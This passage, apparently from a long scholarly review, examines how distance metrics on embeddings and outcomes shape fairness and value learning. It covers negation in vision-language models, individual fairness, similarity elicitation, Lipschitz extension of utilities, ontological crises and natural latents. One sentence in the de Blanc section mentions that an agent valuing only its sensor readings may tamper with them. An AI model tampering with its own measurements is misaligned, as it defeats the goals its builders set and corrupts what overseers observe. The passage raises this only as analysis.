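Two such models are like two maps of the same landscape. The length of a walk on the ground doesn't depend on which map is used, but the straight-line distance on paper does. Syrota and colleagues show that straight-line distances between hidden numbers can be identified only if the surface has no curvature. They trained 30 models from different starting points on handwritten digits and did the same for photographs of faces. In both cases, path distances varied less across models than straight-line distances did, even though the model for faces was not guaranteed to meet the second assumption.

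The path distance, however, requires a metric on the data, and Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the result. They add that most data come with units, which make a metric much easier to choose. But units don't determine how many points of humidity are worth one degree. Syrota and colleagues also note that the discrete metric is identified, so two teams can agree on a distance that is of little use to either.

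### "The patient is not alive"

Adding a single word to a sentence can reverse what matters about it. To the patient's family, "the patient is alive" and "the patient is not alive" are about as far apart as two sentences can be.

Researchers have tested whether networks separate such pairs, mainly with networks like CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space. CLIP's contrastive training moves each image closer to its own caption and further from other images' captions. Most of those other captions describe different things, so a network can usually match an image to its caption by the objects mentioned, ignoring words like "no" and "not".

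*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find images that contain one thing and lack another, and whether it can choose the right description of an image from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) reports that leading models scored close to chance on tests with negation and tended to treat denials as affirmations. Later training on captions with negation has helped, but *Bi-MCQ* describes the problem as unresolved and attributes it to the way training compares images with text as well as to a shortage of examples.

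*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that give written answers to questions about images. The models did much worse on 7,379 questions with negation than on the original questions without it. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so the larger models released since may well do better. But a model that answers such questions correctly might still produce embeddings that put a sentence close to its negation.

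Whether that closeness is a fault depends on the purpose. A doctor searching a patient's records for everything about penicillin wants to find both "penicillin is safe for her" and "penicillin is not safe for her", so a search engine should put the two close together. A nurse about to give the patient a penicillin injection needs a distance that puts them far apart.

### If all networks agreed

If all networks ended up with the same distances, training decisions would matter much less. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this is happening. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, their distances between items become more alike. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh,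 Cheung and colleagues count two models as aligned if both place the same items close together.

The similarity is impressive because a network trained only on text has never processed a picture, but later work has weakened the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better models are more alike by only one measure, the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. That measure depends little on distances. Four outcomes at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as four at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,001, though the gap between the pairs is 111 times as large in the second set. Bounding lost value requires knowing the sizes of such gaps.

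*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the claim on technical grounds. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the challenge, part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share a structure but rejects the claim that they are converging on a Platonic reality.

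*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform", so whether two networks' distances agree depends on which transforms are allowed. If the transform can only rotate the embeddings or rescale them all equally, the distances differ at most in their unit. If it can stretch some directions more than others, as $D$ does in the film example, the networks can satisfy the hypothesis and still place different outcomes close together.

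If better tests confirm the convergence, the networks might agree because the world has only one natural structure of similarity, or because people trained them in similar ways. Photographs and texts record what people thought worth photographing and writing about, and many vision networks learn to disregard the same list of transformations. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that networks become insensitive to the variations they meet in training, so similar training should produce similar insensitivities. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with rotation, adding one transformation made a network much worse at telling which way up a picture was, which supports this prediction. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary both what networks learn to disregard and what people chose to record, then check whether the distances still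 converge.

Defenders of convergence can reply that networks with quite different objectives, such as solving jigsaws and classifying objects, matched human judgments of small patches about equally well. This suggests that some features help with almost any task of prediction. But a distance that is good for prediction can still be a poor guide to what is at stake. In Huh and colleagues' account, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes it, the ideal embedding reflects how often events occur together. The product of the embeddings of two events $a$ and $b$ equals their pointwise mutual information,

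$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a fire engine, one in 10,000 contains a burning house, and half of the scenes with a burning house also contain a fire engine. The two occur together 500 times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500. Every network that reached this ideal would place fire engines close to burning houses. If the forecast was a fire engine driving past and the outcome was a house burning down, the forecast would therefore count as nearly right.

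## Can people's judgments of similarity supply the right metric?

A modeller can ask people how far apart two outcomes are, instead of relying on training to set a sensible distance between fire engines and burning houses. Computer scientists who study fairness have done this most openly, because they wanted the metric to express a moral judgment.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition known as *individual fairness*, by which similar people should receive similar treatment. Suppose a bank's program gives each applicant $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over its possible decisions. Let $d$ be a metric on applicants and $D$ a distance between distributions. The program is individually fair if, for all applicants $x$ and $y$,

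$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y).$$

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1. If the bank can only lend or refuse, and $D$ is total variation, the left side is the difference between the two applicants' chances of getting a loan. A lending policy is then a function with values from 0 to 1, and it is fair exactly when it belongs to the class of $d$. Whoever chooses the metric therefore determines which policies the bank may adopt.

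### Three loan applicants

Ana and Ben have never missed a payment, but Cara has missed many. Ana has a low income, and Ben and Cara have high incomes. A *repayment metric* puts Ana and Ben at distance 0 from each other and Cara at distance 1 from both. An *income metric* puts Ben and Cara at distance 0 from each other and Ana at distance 1 from both.

| Policy | Repayment metric | Income metric |
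|---|---|---|
| Lend to Ana and Ben, refuse Cara | Fair | Unfair |
| Lend to Ben and Cara, refuse Ana | Unfair | Fair |
| Lend only to Cara | Fair | Unfair |
| Lend to all three, or to none | Fair | Fair |

The first two policies treat Ana and Cara in opposite ways, and each is fair by one metric and unfair by the other. The third policy looks absurd, but the repayment metric permits it because a distance measures only how different two borrowers are, not which of them should do better. The metric requires the bank to treat Ana and Ben alike, but it doesn't imply that reliable borrowers should do better than unreliable ones. Dwork and colleagues leave that preference to the company, which chooses the fair policy that minimises its own expected loss. In their example, one advertiser wants customers with good credit and another wants customers with poor credit, and both can use the same metric.

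Dwork and colleagues say the metric should reflect who is truly similar for the task at hand or, failing that, society's best approximation. They expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They point out that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. But they call justifying the assumption that a suitable metric is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

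### What the metric must already contain

Will Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that nobody can build the metric without first deciding what is fair. Suppose two college applicants have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a poorer family. A metric that ignores wealth might put them 0.01 apart, so a program that gives them chances of admission of 0.9 and 0.7 counts as unfair. That verdict seems right only because we had already judged that a family's wealth shouldn't count.

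Fleisher then compares two universities. One uses a program that prefers white applicants, because it learned from past decisions, and because racism on campus and in the job market makes white students more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For either university, someone could write a metric by which its program treats similar people similarly. The condition doesn't determine which metric to use, so something else must explain the moral difference between the two cases.

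*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) makes this dependence part of its method. The study examines whether race belongs in a metric for comparing criminal defendants. The researchers take pairs of defendants who are highly similar under a metric but have very different risk scores, and ask people whether the difference in scores is fair. If the metric is good, people should call the difference unfair. The researchers thus start from people's judgments of fairness and use them to test the metric.

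Fleisher also objects that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness. A college can meet this condition by rejecting every applicant, and a court can still meet it after raising every defendant's risk score by the same unjustified amount, because the condition limits only the differences between people's scores. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) describes these as two ways of gerrymandering the condition.

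Averaging many people's similarity judgments removes random errors but not shared prejudices. If every judge places applicants from a poor district 0.2 too far from the rest, the average is also off by 0.2, however many judges there are. Fleisher recommends also checking statistics for whole groups, such as whether a program makes errors at the same rate for Black and white defendants.

The last objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire retakes a test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. Fleisher takes the indecision to mean that Bridget and Claire are equally far from an ideal applicant, both before and after the retake. But the extra points bring Claire closer to the ideal while Bridget stays where she was, so the two distances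 can't be equal both times.

This argument damages a utility more than a metric. The committee could put Bridget and Claire 0.1 apart and count the 20 points as 0.01 without contradiction, because a metric limits how differently the committee may treat two applicants and doesn't have to rank them. Being unable to choose between two people doesn't imply that they are equally far from a third. But the committee would have trouble explaining why it chose 0.1 rather than 0.3.

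A defender can accept that the metric contains moral judgments and call this an advantage, because people can inspect and contest a published metric, whereas a loan officer's hunch about who resembles whom leaves no record. If the bank publishes its repayment metric, Cara can point out that she missed her payments while she was in hospital, and ask the regulator to put her closer to Ben. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of unfairness. Under Dwork and colleagues' condition, two applicants and their chances of a loan are enough to show a failure.

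Fleisher considers a related reply, that a metric is useful because it collects judgments people have already made, and finds it promising. The reply doesn't make individual fairness a definition of fairness, but a bank's customers may not need a definition. The reply is weaker when the metric is a neural network with millions of weights. Customers could still dispute the distance between two particular people, but they couldn't tell from reading the metric which differences between people affect that distance.

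### Questions people can answer

Few people could say whether two loan applicants are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) therefore relies mainly on an easier question, whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third. An "arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well, gives the answers.

The method begins with one reference applicant, $r$. The arbiter's comparisons sort all the other applicants by their distance from $r$, and a small number of numerical questions then attach distances to the sorted list. For 1,000 applicants, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, or about 28 hours at ten seconds each. The estimated distance between applicants $x$ and $y$ is

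$$d_r(x,y)=|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|.$$

This estimate is never more than the true distance, by the triangle inequality, but it can be much less. If two applicants are both 0.4 from $r$, the estimate is zero, although they may be as much as 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several reference applicants and uses the largest estimate for each pair.

Underestimating distances is safe for fairness, because a program that meets the limits set by the smaller distances also meets those set by the true ones. But a modeller who used the method on outcomes to bound lost value, and kept the Lipschitz constant from the true metric, could get a bound smaller than the actual loss.

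The estimates can also contradict the arbiter's judgments. Everyone consulted may say that one applicant is more like a second than like a third, but the finished metric may reverse that order if the reference applicants are badly placed. Ilvento's main results are theorems that assume either a single arbiter or several who always agree.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) collected people's judgments without trying to build a metric from them. They showed 43 undergraduates pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether a program predicting reoffending should treat the two equally. Each student judged 50 random pairs. Together they asked for equal treatment 1,432 times, an average of about 33 per student. The answers didn't have to fit any metric, so a student could want the same treatment for A and B, and for B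 and C, but not for A and C.

The researchers then trained a program under each student's demands. Without any demands, the best program was wrong about 32% of defendants. Under the most restrictive sets of demands, the error reached 50%, no better than chance. The number of demands explained only part of the difference in error. Among students who had made about 16 demands, error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points when the program could let the chances of two people in a pair differ by up to 0.3. But each student saw a random selection of pairs, so some of this variation may come from the pairs rather than from the students' ideas of fairness. Jung and colleagues also caution that the students were not people such a program would affect.

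*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring disagreement. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts reoffending to help American judges decide on bail. Twenty people who had served on juries read about the same 200 defendants, estimated how likely each was to reoffend, and said whether they would grant bail. On average, they would have granted it to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

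The researchers fitted metrics to the estimates of risk, so that defendants with similar ratings were close together. On COMPAS's own scores, a metric fitted this way contradicted 29% to 38% of new comparisons, depending on the size of the score difference. Ordinary Euclidean distance between the defendants' features contradicted 31% to 40%. The improvement was small, and even a perfect fit would not determine who should get bail, because two jurors could agree on every defendant's risk, and so on every distance, but disagree about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

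People may also care about features that researchers don't expect. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) reports two studies, with 58 and 66 participants, in which people could mark a program's loan decisions as unfair and change the weight it gave each attribute. Many changed the weights of attributes other than legally protected ones such as sex.

### Learning what people want from what they find alike

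Similarity judgments can also help a machine learn what people value. In *SIRL* (2023), Andreea Bobu and colleagues ask people which behaviours are alike before the robot learns a reward. The robot is meant to learn which differences to represent from people's answers, and which of those differences are good from later training.

Suppose a robot carries meals through a hospital ward. It can pass close to a patient's bed or far from it, and to the left or right of a trolley. If people call two routes alike whenever they pass equally close to the bed, the robot learns an embedding that records only closeness. A lonely patient who wants the robot nearby and a tired one who wants it to keep away can then both teach it quickly, since it only has to learn whether closeness is good. But a nurse who needs the left side of the trolley clear can't teach it that preference, because routes that differ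 only in which side they take have the same embedding, and any reward computed from the embedding is the same for both.

The metric in this example is neutral between the two patients, who want opposite things, but not between the patients and the nurse. Neutrality between the patients is an advantage over learning one person's reward directly, because the robot can reuse the embedding for many people who care about the same features. But whoever answers the similarity questions decides which concerns later users can express.

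In the extreme case, people's judgments of similarity exactly match the differences in one person's utility between outcomes. The judgments then already contain that person's values, except for the direction of preference.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an AI agent learns values more safely if its similarity judgments resemble people's. They used a multi-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. The actions were short written descriptions, and the rewards came from people's value judgments about them. Wynn and colleagues collected similarity judgments of the descriptions from people and several language models. Agents whose representations were closer to people's explored more safely and generalised better. This held for ten aspects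 of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness.

Suppose an agent has learned that returning a lost wallet is good, and must use similarity to guess the value of two actions it hasn't tried: keeping a lost wallet and returning a lost umbrella. If it compares actions by subject matter, keeping the wallet is the closer match, so the agent may try it and do harm. It guesses correctly if it compares them by moral character, because returning the umbrella is then closer.

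The study is good evidence that human similarity judgments help agents learn human values. It is weaker evidence that value-neutral judgments would help, because people comparing written descriptions of actions may already consider how good or bad the actions are. To test the two kinds of similarity separately, researchers could ask one group to compare only the subject matter of the actions and another to compare only their moral importance, then train agents on each set of answers.

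### Alike in appearance, in kind or in importance

In the ward photographs, switching off the lamp changes the picture most, although the patient's death matters most. If a modeller only asks people which of two photographs is more similar to a third, some may judge by appearance and others by importance, and the modeller won't know which basis each person used.

DreamSim and LPIPS, the distances fitted to human judgments of images, mostly reflect quick impressions of appearance. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), aims instead to match human judgments at several levels of abstraction. A child may see two dogs as the same kind of thing while a breeder sees different breeds, so a network that matches people's judgments at only one level will sometimes differ from them at another.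 But categorizing things more accurately does not show how much the differences between them matter. An image network could reproduce human categories very well and still place a sleeping patient close to a dead one, because both are people in hospital beds.

The wording can also change people's answers when they know the question is about fairness. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed 1,000 people pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that were alike in meaning but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. The participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed how the average American would answer. Each person judged 20 of the 1,500 pairs, and at least ten people judged each pair.

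Compared with younger people, those aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of accepting different treatment when they gave their own view, but 1.27 times the odds when they predicted the average American's. The share of people's answers that were the same for both questions ranged from 73% among LGBTQ+ participants to 90% among those over 67. A modeller who asks people what most people think may therefore get a different metric from one who asks for their own view. The order of two items can also matter, as Tversky found with North Korea and China.

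### When people disagree

In the same study, the typical pair had a disagreement score of 0.56, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen answers about it differ. Lerner and colleagues selected contentious pairs, so this score overstates how much people disagree in general. The typical score in the larger collection they drew from was about 0.2. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) also reports "substantial disagreement" about which pairs of texts a program must treat equally, but suggests that experts and people with a stake in the decision would disagree less.

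Some of the disagreement followed social lines. People whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of graduates of accepting different treatment for the two comments. Yet a program trained on one group's answers did not usually predict that group's answers better than programs trained on other groups did. For people who belonged to particular combinations of groups, training a program for each group and weighting the programs equally gave better predictions than training a single program on all the answers. Equal weighting makes a member of a small group count for more than a member of a large one, so it too is a decision about whose judgments matter.

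Ilvento suggests merging the metrics of different arbiters, for example by taking either the smallest or the largest distance for each pair. The choice may make little difference when the disagreements are small. But suppose one arbiter supplies the repayment metric for the three loan applicants and another supplies the income metric. Taking the smaller distances puts Ana and Cara both at distance zero from Ben, so the bank must give all three the same chance of a loan. Taking the larger distances puts every pair at distance 1, so the bank may give each applicant any chance at all.

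Ilvento recommends that arbiters who strongly disagree discuss the particular cases on which they differ, and does not expect a formula to settle such disagreements. People may find it easier to agree about Ana and Cara than about a general theory of fair lending. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society, but notes that if each arbiter has a separate metric, a later panel can add or remove metrics without starting again.

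In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shrey Shah (2026) calculates how far a program must move people's scores to satisfy several standards at once. In Shah's framework, a community judges separately which people are similar and how large a gap between their scores is acceptable. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under one possible standard, the first and second scores may differ by at most 1/6, and so may the third and fourth. Another standard sets the same limit for the second and third. A program can meet either standard alone without moving any score by more than 1/12. To meet both, it must bring the first and last scores within 1/2 of each other, so at least one score has to move by at least 1/4, three times as far.

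With $n$ people, a program that must satisfy every possible standard before anyone knows which one applies may have to move scores up to $n-1$ times as far as it would for the most demanding standard alone. Asking more questions can reduce how far scores must move by ruling out some standards. But if two communities give clear but conflicting answers, more questions about similarity won't resolve the conflict, and Shah calls combining their rules "a further normative choice".

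## Does the metric decide how values extend to outcomes nobody has judged?

The people in these studies judged defendants, loan applicants and online comments, which are all familiar. A modeller may also need utilities for outcomes that nobody has considered, such as a world with new kinds of minds. What people do and say covers only part of what they care about, so a machine has to predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the "value generalization problem" in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. One approach is to start from the outcomes people have judged and assume that utility changes slowly with distance.

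### From judged outcomes to a new one

Suppose people have given utilities to a finite list of outcomes, and the modeller has a metric $d$ and assumes a Lipschitz constant of $L$. The utility of a new outcome $x$ can then differ from that of a judged outcome $a$ by at most $L\,d(a,x)$. Each judged outcome therefore puts a floor under $U(x)$ and a ceiling over it. The highest floor and the lowest ceiling confine $U(x)$ to an interval:

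$$\max_{a}\bigl(U(a)-L\,d(a,x)\bigr)\;\le\;U(x)\;\le\;\min_{a}\bigl(U(a)+L\,d(a,x)\bigr).$$

Mathematicians call this the McShane-Whitney extension, after Hassler Whitney and McShane's *Extension of range of functions* (1934). The modeller can't narrow the interval without assuming more, because the formula at each end is a utility function that fits all the judgments.

*Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) gives a short proof for the upper end. By the triangle inequality, going from $x$ to another outcome $x'$ changes each distance $d(a,x)$ by at most $d(x,x')$. Each term in the formula therefore changes by at most $L\,d(x,x')$, and so does the smallest term. The formula also gives $U(b)$ for a judged outcome $b$, because the term for $b$ is $U(b)$ and no other term is smaller, since the judged utilities obey the same limit.

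The same argument with the signs reversed works for the lower end, whose formula appears in *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* (2018). *Metric spaces of walks and Lipschitz duality on graphs* (2025) adds that every weighted average of the two formulas is also a valid extension, so $U(x)$ could be any number in the interval.

Now let a flourishing human life have utility 1 and a rock utility 0, and put them at distance 1. The new outcome is an emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. A physical metric compares what things are made of, so it puts the emulation's hardware close to the rock. A functional metric compares what things do, such as remembering, planning and answering questions, so it puts the emulation close to the human. The Lipschitz constant is 1 under both metrics.

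| Metric | Distance from rock | Distance from human | Limits from the rock | Limits from the human | Utility of the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 1.95 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Functional | 0.95 | 0.1 | −0.95 to 0.95 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 0.95 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these distances. Both rows use the same judged utilities and the same constant, so in this example the choice of metric decides whether an emulation's life has value, which philosophers disagree about.

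A larger constant would widen the intervals. With a constant of 2, they are −0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1.2, which are still far apart. They first touch when the constant reaches 5, at a utility of 0.5. To stay open-minded about the emulation, the modeller would have to let utility change five times as fast as the judgments about humans and rocks require. The physical metric would then also allow the emulation to be half a unit worse than the rock.

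The metric constrains utility much less for outcomes far from everything people have judged. If something is at distance 3 from both the human and the rock, its utility can be anywhere from −2 to 3 when the constant is 1. A cautious agent might use the lower end of each interval. But the lower end never exceeds the highest judged utility, so this agent would never expect anything new to be better than the best outcome it already knew. It would also rate very unfamiliar outcomes below a rock simply because they were unfamiliar.

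### Carrying a utility into a new model

The extension theorem assumes that the judged and new outcomes belong to one model of the world, but an agent may replace its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects. An *ontological crisis* occurs when a goal no longer has a clear meaning in the agent's new model.

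An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensor readings, because it keeps the same sensors when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent that cares only about readings may tamper with them instead.

De Blanc's own method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

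To find $\phi$, the method also looks for a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as from the new model directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. Let $T_0^m$ and $T_1^m$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $m$ in the old and new models, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the tables of sensor probabilities. The method minimises

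$$\sum_m\Bigl[D(T_1^m\,\|\,\psi T_0^m\phi)+D(T_0^m\,\|\,\phi T_1^m\psi)\Bigr]+D(S_1\,\|\,S_0\phi)+D(S_0\,\|\,S_1\psi).$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences for all the states in a table. This divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another.

In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. A simple search found a map that matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and sends the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about a half. In the new model, the right end has utility 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

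The result is less clear if the agent's goal was to stand on the third of the four squares. Under the same map, the fourth of the five squares has utility 1 and the middle one has utility 0.496. The middle square gets that utility because of its position in the corridor, regardless of why the agent wanted the third square. If the agent wanted to be one step from the exit, the middle square should probably have utility 0.

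The method measures closeness with $D$, and the formula doesn't contain the utility, so an error about a state that matters enormously counts no more than the same error about a trivial one. Suppose the old model distinguishes a sleeping patient with pleasant dreams from one with nightmares, but both states produce the same sensor readings and play the same part in every prediction. Swapping the two states in the maps leaves the sum unchanged but reverses the agent's preference between them.

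De Blanc treats the agent's sensors as fixed, but someone had to choose them, and in the case of the emulation that choice can have the same effect as the choice of metric. If the agent has only a microphone, an emulation that talks like a person produces readings similar to a person's, so the best map will probably send the emulation mostly to the person. If the agent has only a scale and a thermometer, the map will probably send it mostly to some inanimate object.

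De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it takes too much computation for large models, and presents it as a starting point. De Blanc also raises the possibility of using a single model in which only some states have utilities, and having the agent generalise to the others. The extension theorem addresses this problem and requires a metric.

### Variables that different minds must share

The strongest hope for a neutral way to translate between models comes from the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values depend on *latent variables*, which are things a model uses to explain observations but which are not directly observed. For example, people care whether a friend is happy, not just whether the friend looks happy. To pursue human values, an AI would need to know what these variables correspond to in its own model,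 which may be organised quite differently.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, find conditions under which a correspondence is certain to exist. Alice and Bob each have a model that makes the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once we know $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ gives us no further information about $X_2$.
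- *Redundancy:* we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

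The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's variable is natural, so that it equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Given Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

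Some values can therefore be carried over without any metric on outcomes. If Alice's utility depends only on the temperature of the gas, and Bob's variable determines that temperature, Bob can calculate her utility exactly. He doesn't need to know how far apart any two temperatures are, or share her preferences.

However, the theorem does not determine how much any variable matters. Alice and Bob may both have temperature in their models while only Alice cares about it. If both their variables are natural, each is a function of the other, but that function need not preserve distances. Bob's model could represent 20, 21 and 22 degrees by the numbers 7, 900 and 8. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly update on this research, acknowledges that we can learn a lot from natural latents about what information a model must pass around, but much less about how to represent it.

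In the emulation example, two agents could agree completely on the variables, with one for whether something is made of living tissue and another for whether it thinks like a person. People have judged the human, which has both features, and the rock, which has neither. Nobody has judged the emulation, which thinks like a person but has no living tissue, so there is no utility to carry over. The physical and functional metrics differ in how much weight they give each feature, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

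The theorem also assumes that the agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and a natural latent doesn't always exist. *Condensation*, a later theory by Sam Eisenstat, allows many latent variables, each linked to the observations it helps to explain. *A summary of condensation* shows that Wentworth and Lorell's agreement result is a special case of Eisenstat's. But *Condensation and relevance* explains that both theories start from "given variables" that the agents already share, and that condensation measures relevance relative to them. Someone who starts from medical records could therefore arrive at different concepts from someone who starts from electricity bills.

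In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately, so measures of closeness are needed again. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. In one of their examples, a coin's bias determines which side comes up most often in 1,000 flips to within about 0.12 bits. That error seems small, but it is larger than the total uncertainty about whether a hospital patient with a 1% chance of dying will survive, which is only 0.08 bits. A translation with an error of 0.12 bits could therefore leave out the patient's survival altogether.

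Small disagreements about predictions can be even more serious. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents with different beliefs about a channel for sending a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the channel works, and the other is almost certain that its output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. This is tiny compared with the message, but the first agent's natural latent contains all million bits and the second's is empty. Constructing the latents differently makes them agree much better about the message, though the general bound on the remaining disagreement is still weak.

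Some readers replied that the two agents really do expect very different worlds, so the divergence is misleading. One suggested treating two predictions as close if they recommend similar policies. This is sensible, but the policies an agent should follow depend on what it wants, so its values would help determine the measure of closeness. Changing the measure would also require new proofs. According to a reply in an online discussion of *Natural latents*, the current ones rely heavily on the way this divergence adds up across independent variables.

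Wentworth and Lorell expect many minds to share concepts, partly because different neural networks seem to converge, but *An ontology of representations* attributes this convergence to the human instruments and theories behind the training data. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need more complicated structures built from several natural latents. One critic of the plan doubts that this will work for love or humour, which may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. If so, the theorem will be more useful for concepts like temperature than for some of the things people value most.

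### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when a concept that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. Until now, everything that thinks like a person has also been made of living tissue. A utility that counts people could therefore be counting either feature, or any mixture of the two:

$$U=\alpha\cdot(\text{living tissue})+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{thinks like a person}).$$

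Every choice of $\alpha$ gives the human 1 and the rock 0. The emulation gets $1-\alpha$, so the physical metric's interval corresponds to $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.95, and the functional metric's to $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1. The choice of $\alpha$ matters only once an outcome has one feature without the other. The old utility has then splintered, and Armstrong proposes that an AI should become more cautious or ask for guidance.

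To detect splintering, the AI must ignore contrived extensions, such as one that counts every person except those born on a certain Tuesday. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" extensions, which must be simple and agree closely enough with the old utility. This helps eliminate absurd candidates, but "count living tissue" and "count things that think like a person" are both simple.

A related result concerns inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A patient who takes her medicine every day may be acting sensibly on a wish to get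 well, or she may want to stay ill and always do the opposite of what would serve her goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in any reasonable programming language, the second explanation takes only a slightly longer program than the first, because it only reverses both the reward and the planner. Most people would still reject it as needlessly complicated. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one. For instance, the person may want nothing and act out a fixed list of behaviours, or may want only to do whatever she actually does. A true account of human biases would have to be much longer.

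A programmer could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs some *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planners that it can't get from observation. These need not be arbitrary. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions. The theorem is about behaviour rather than extending utilities, but it undermines the hope that a modeller could avoid choosing a metric by taking the simplest account of what people value.

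### Asking about the new cases

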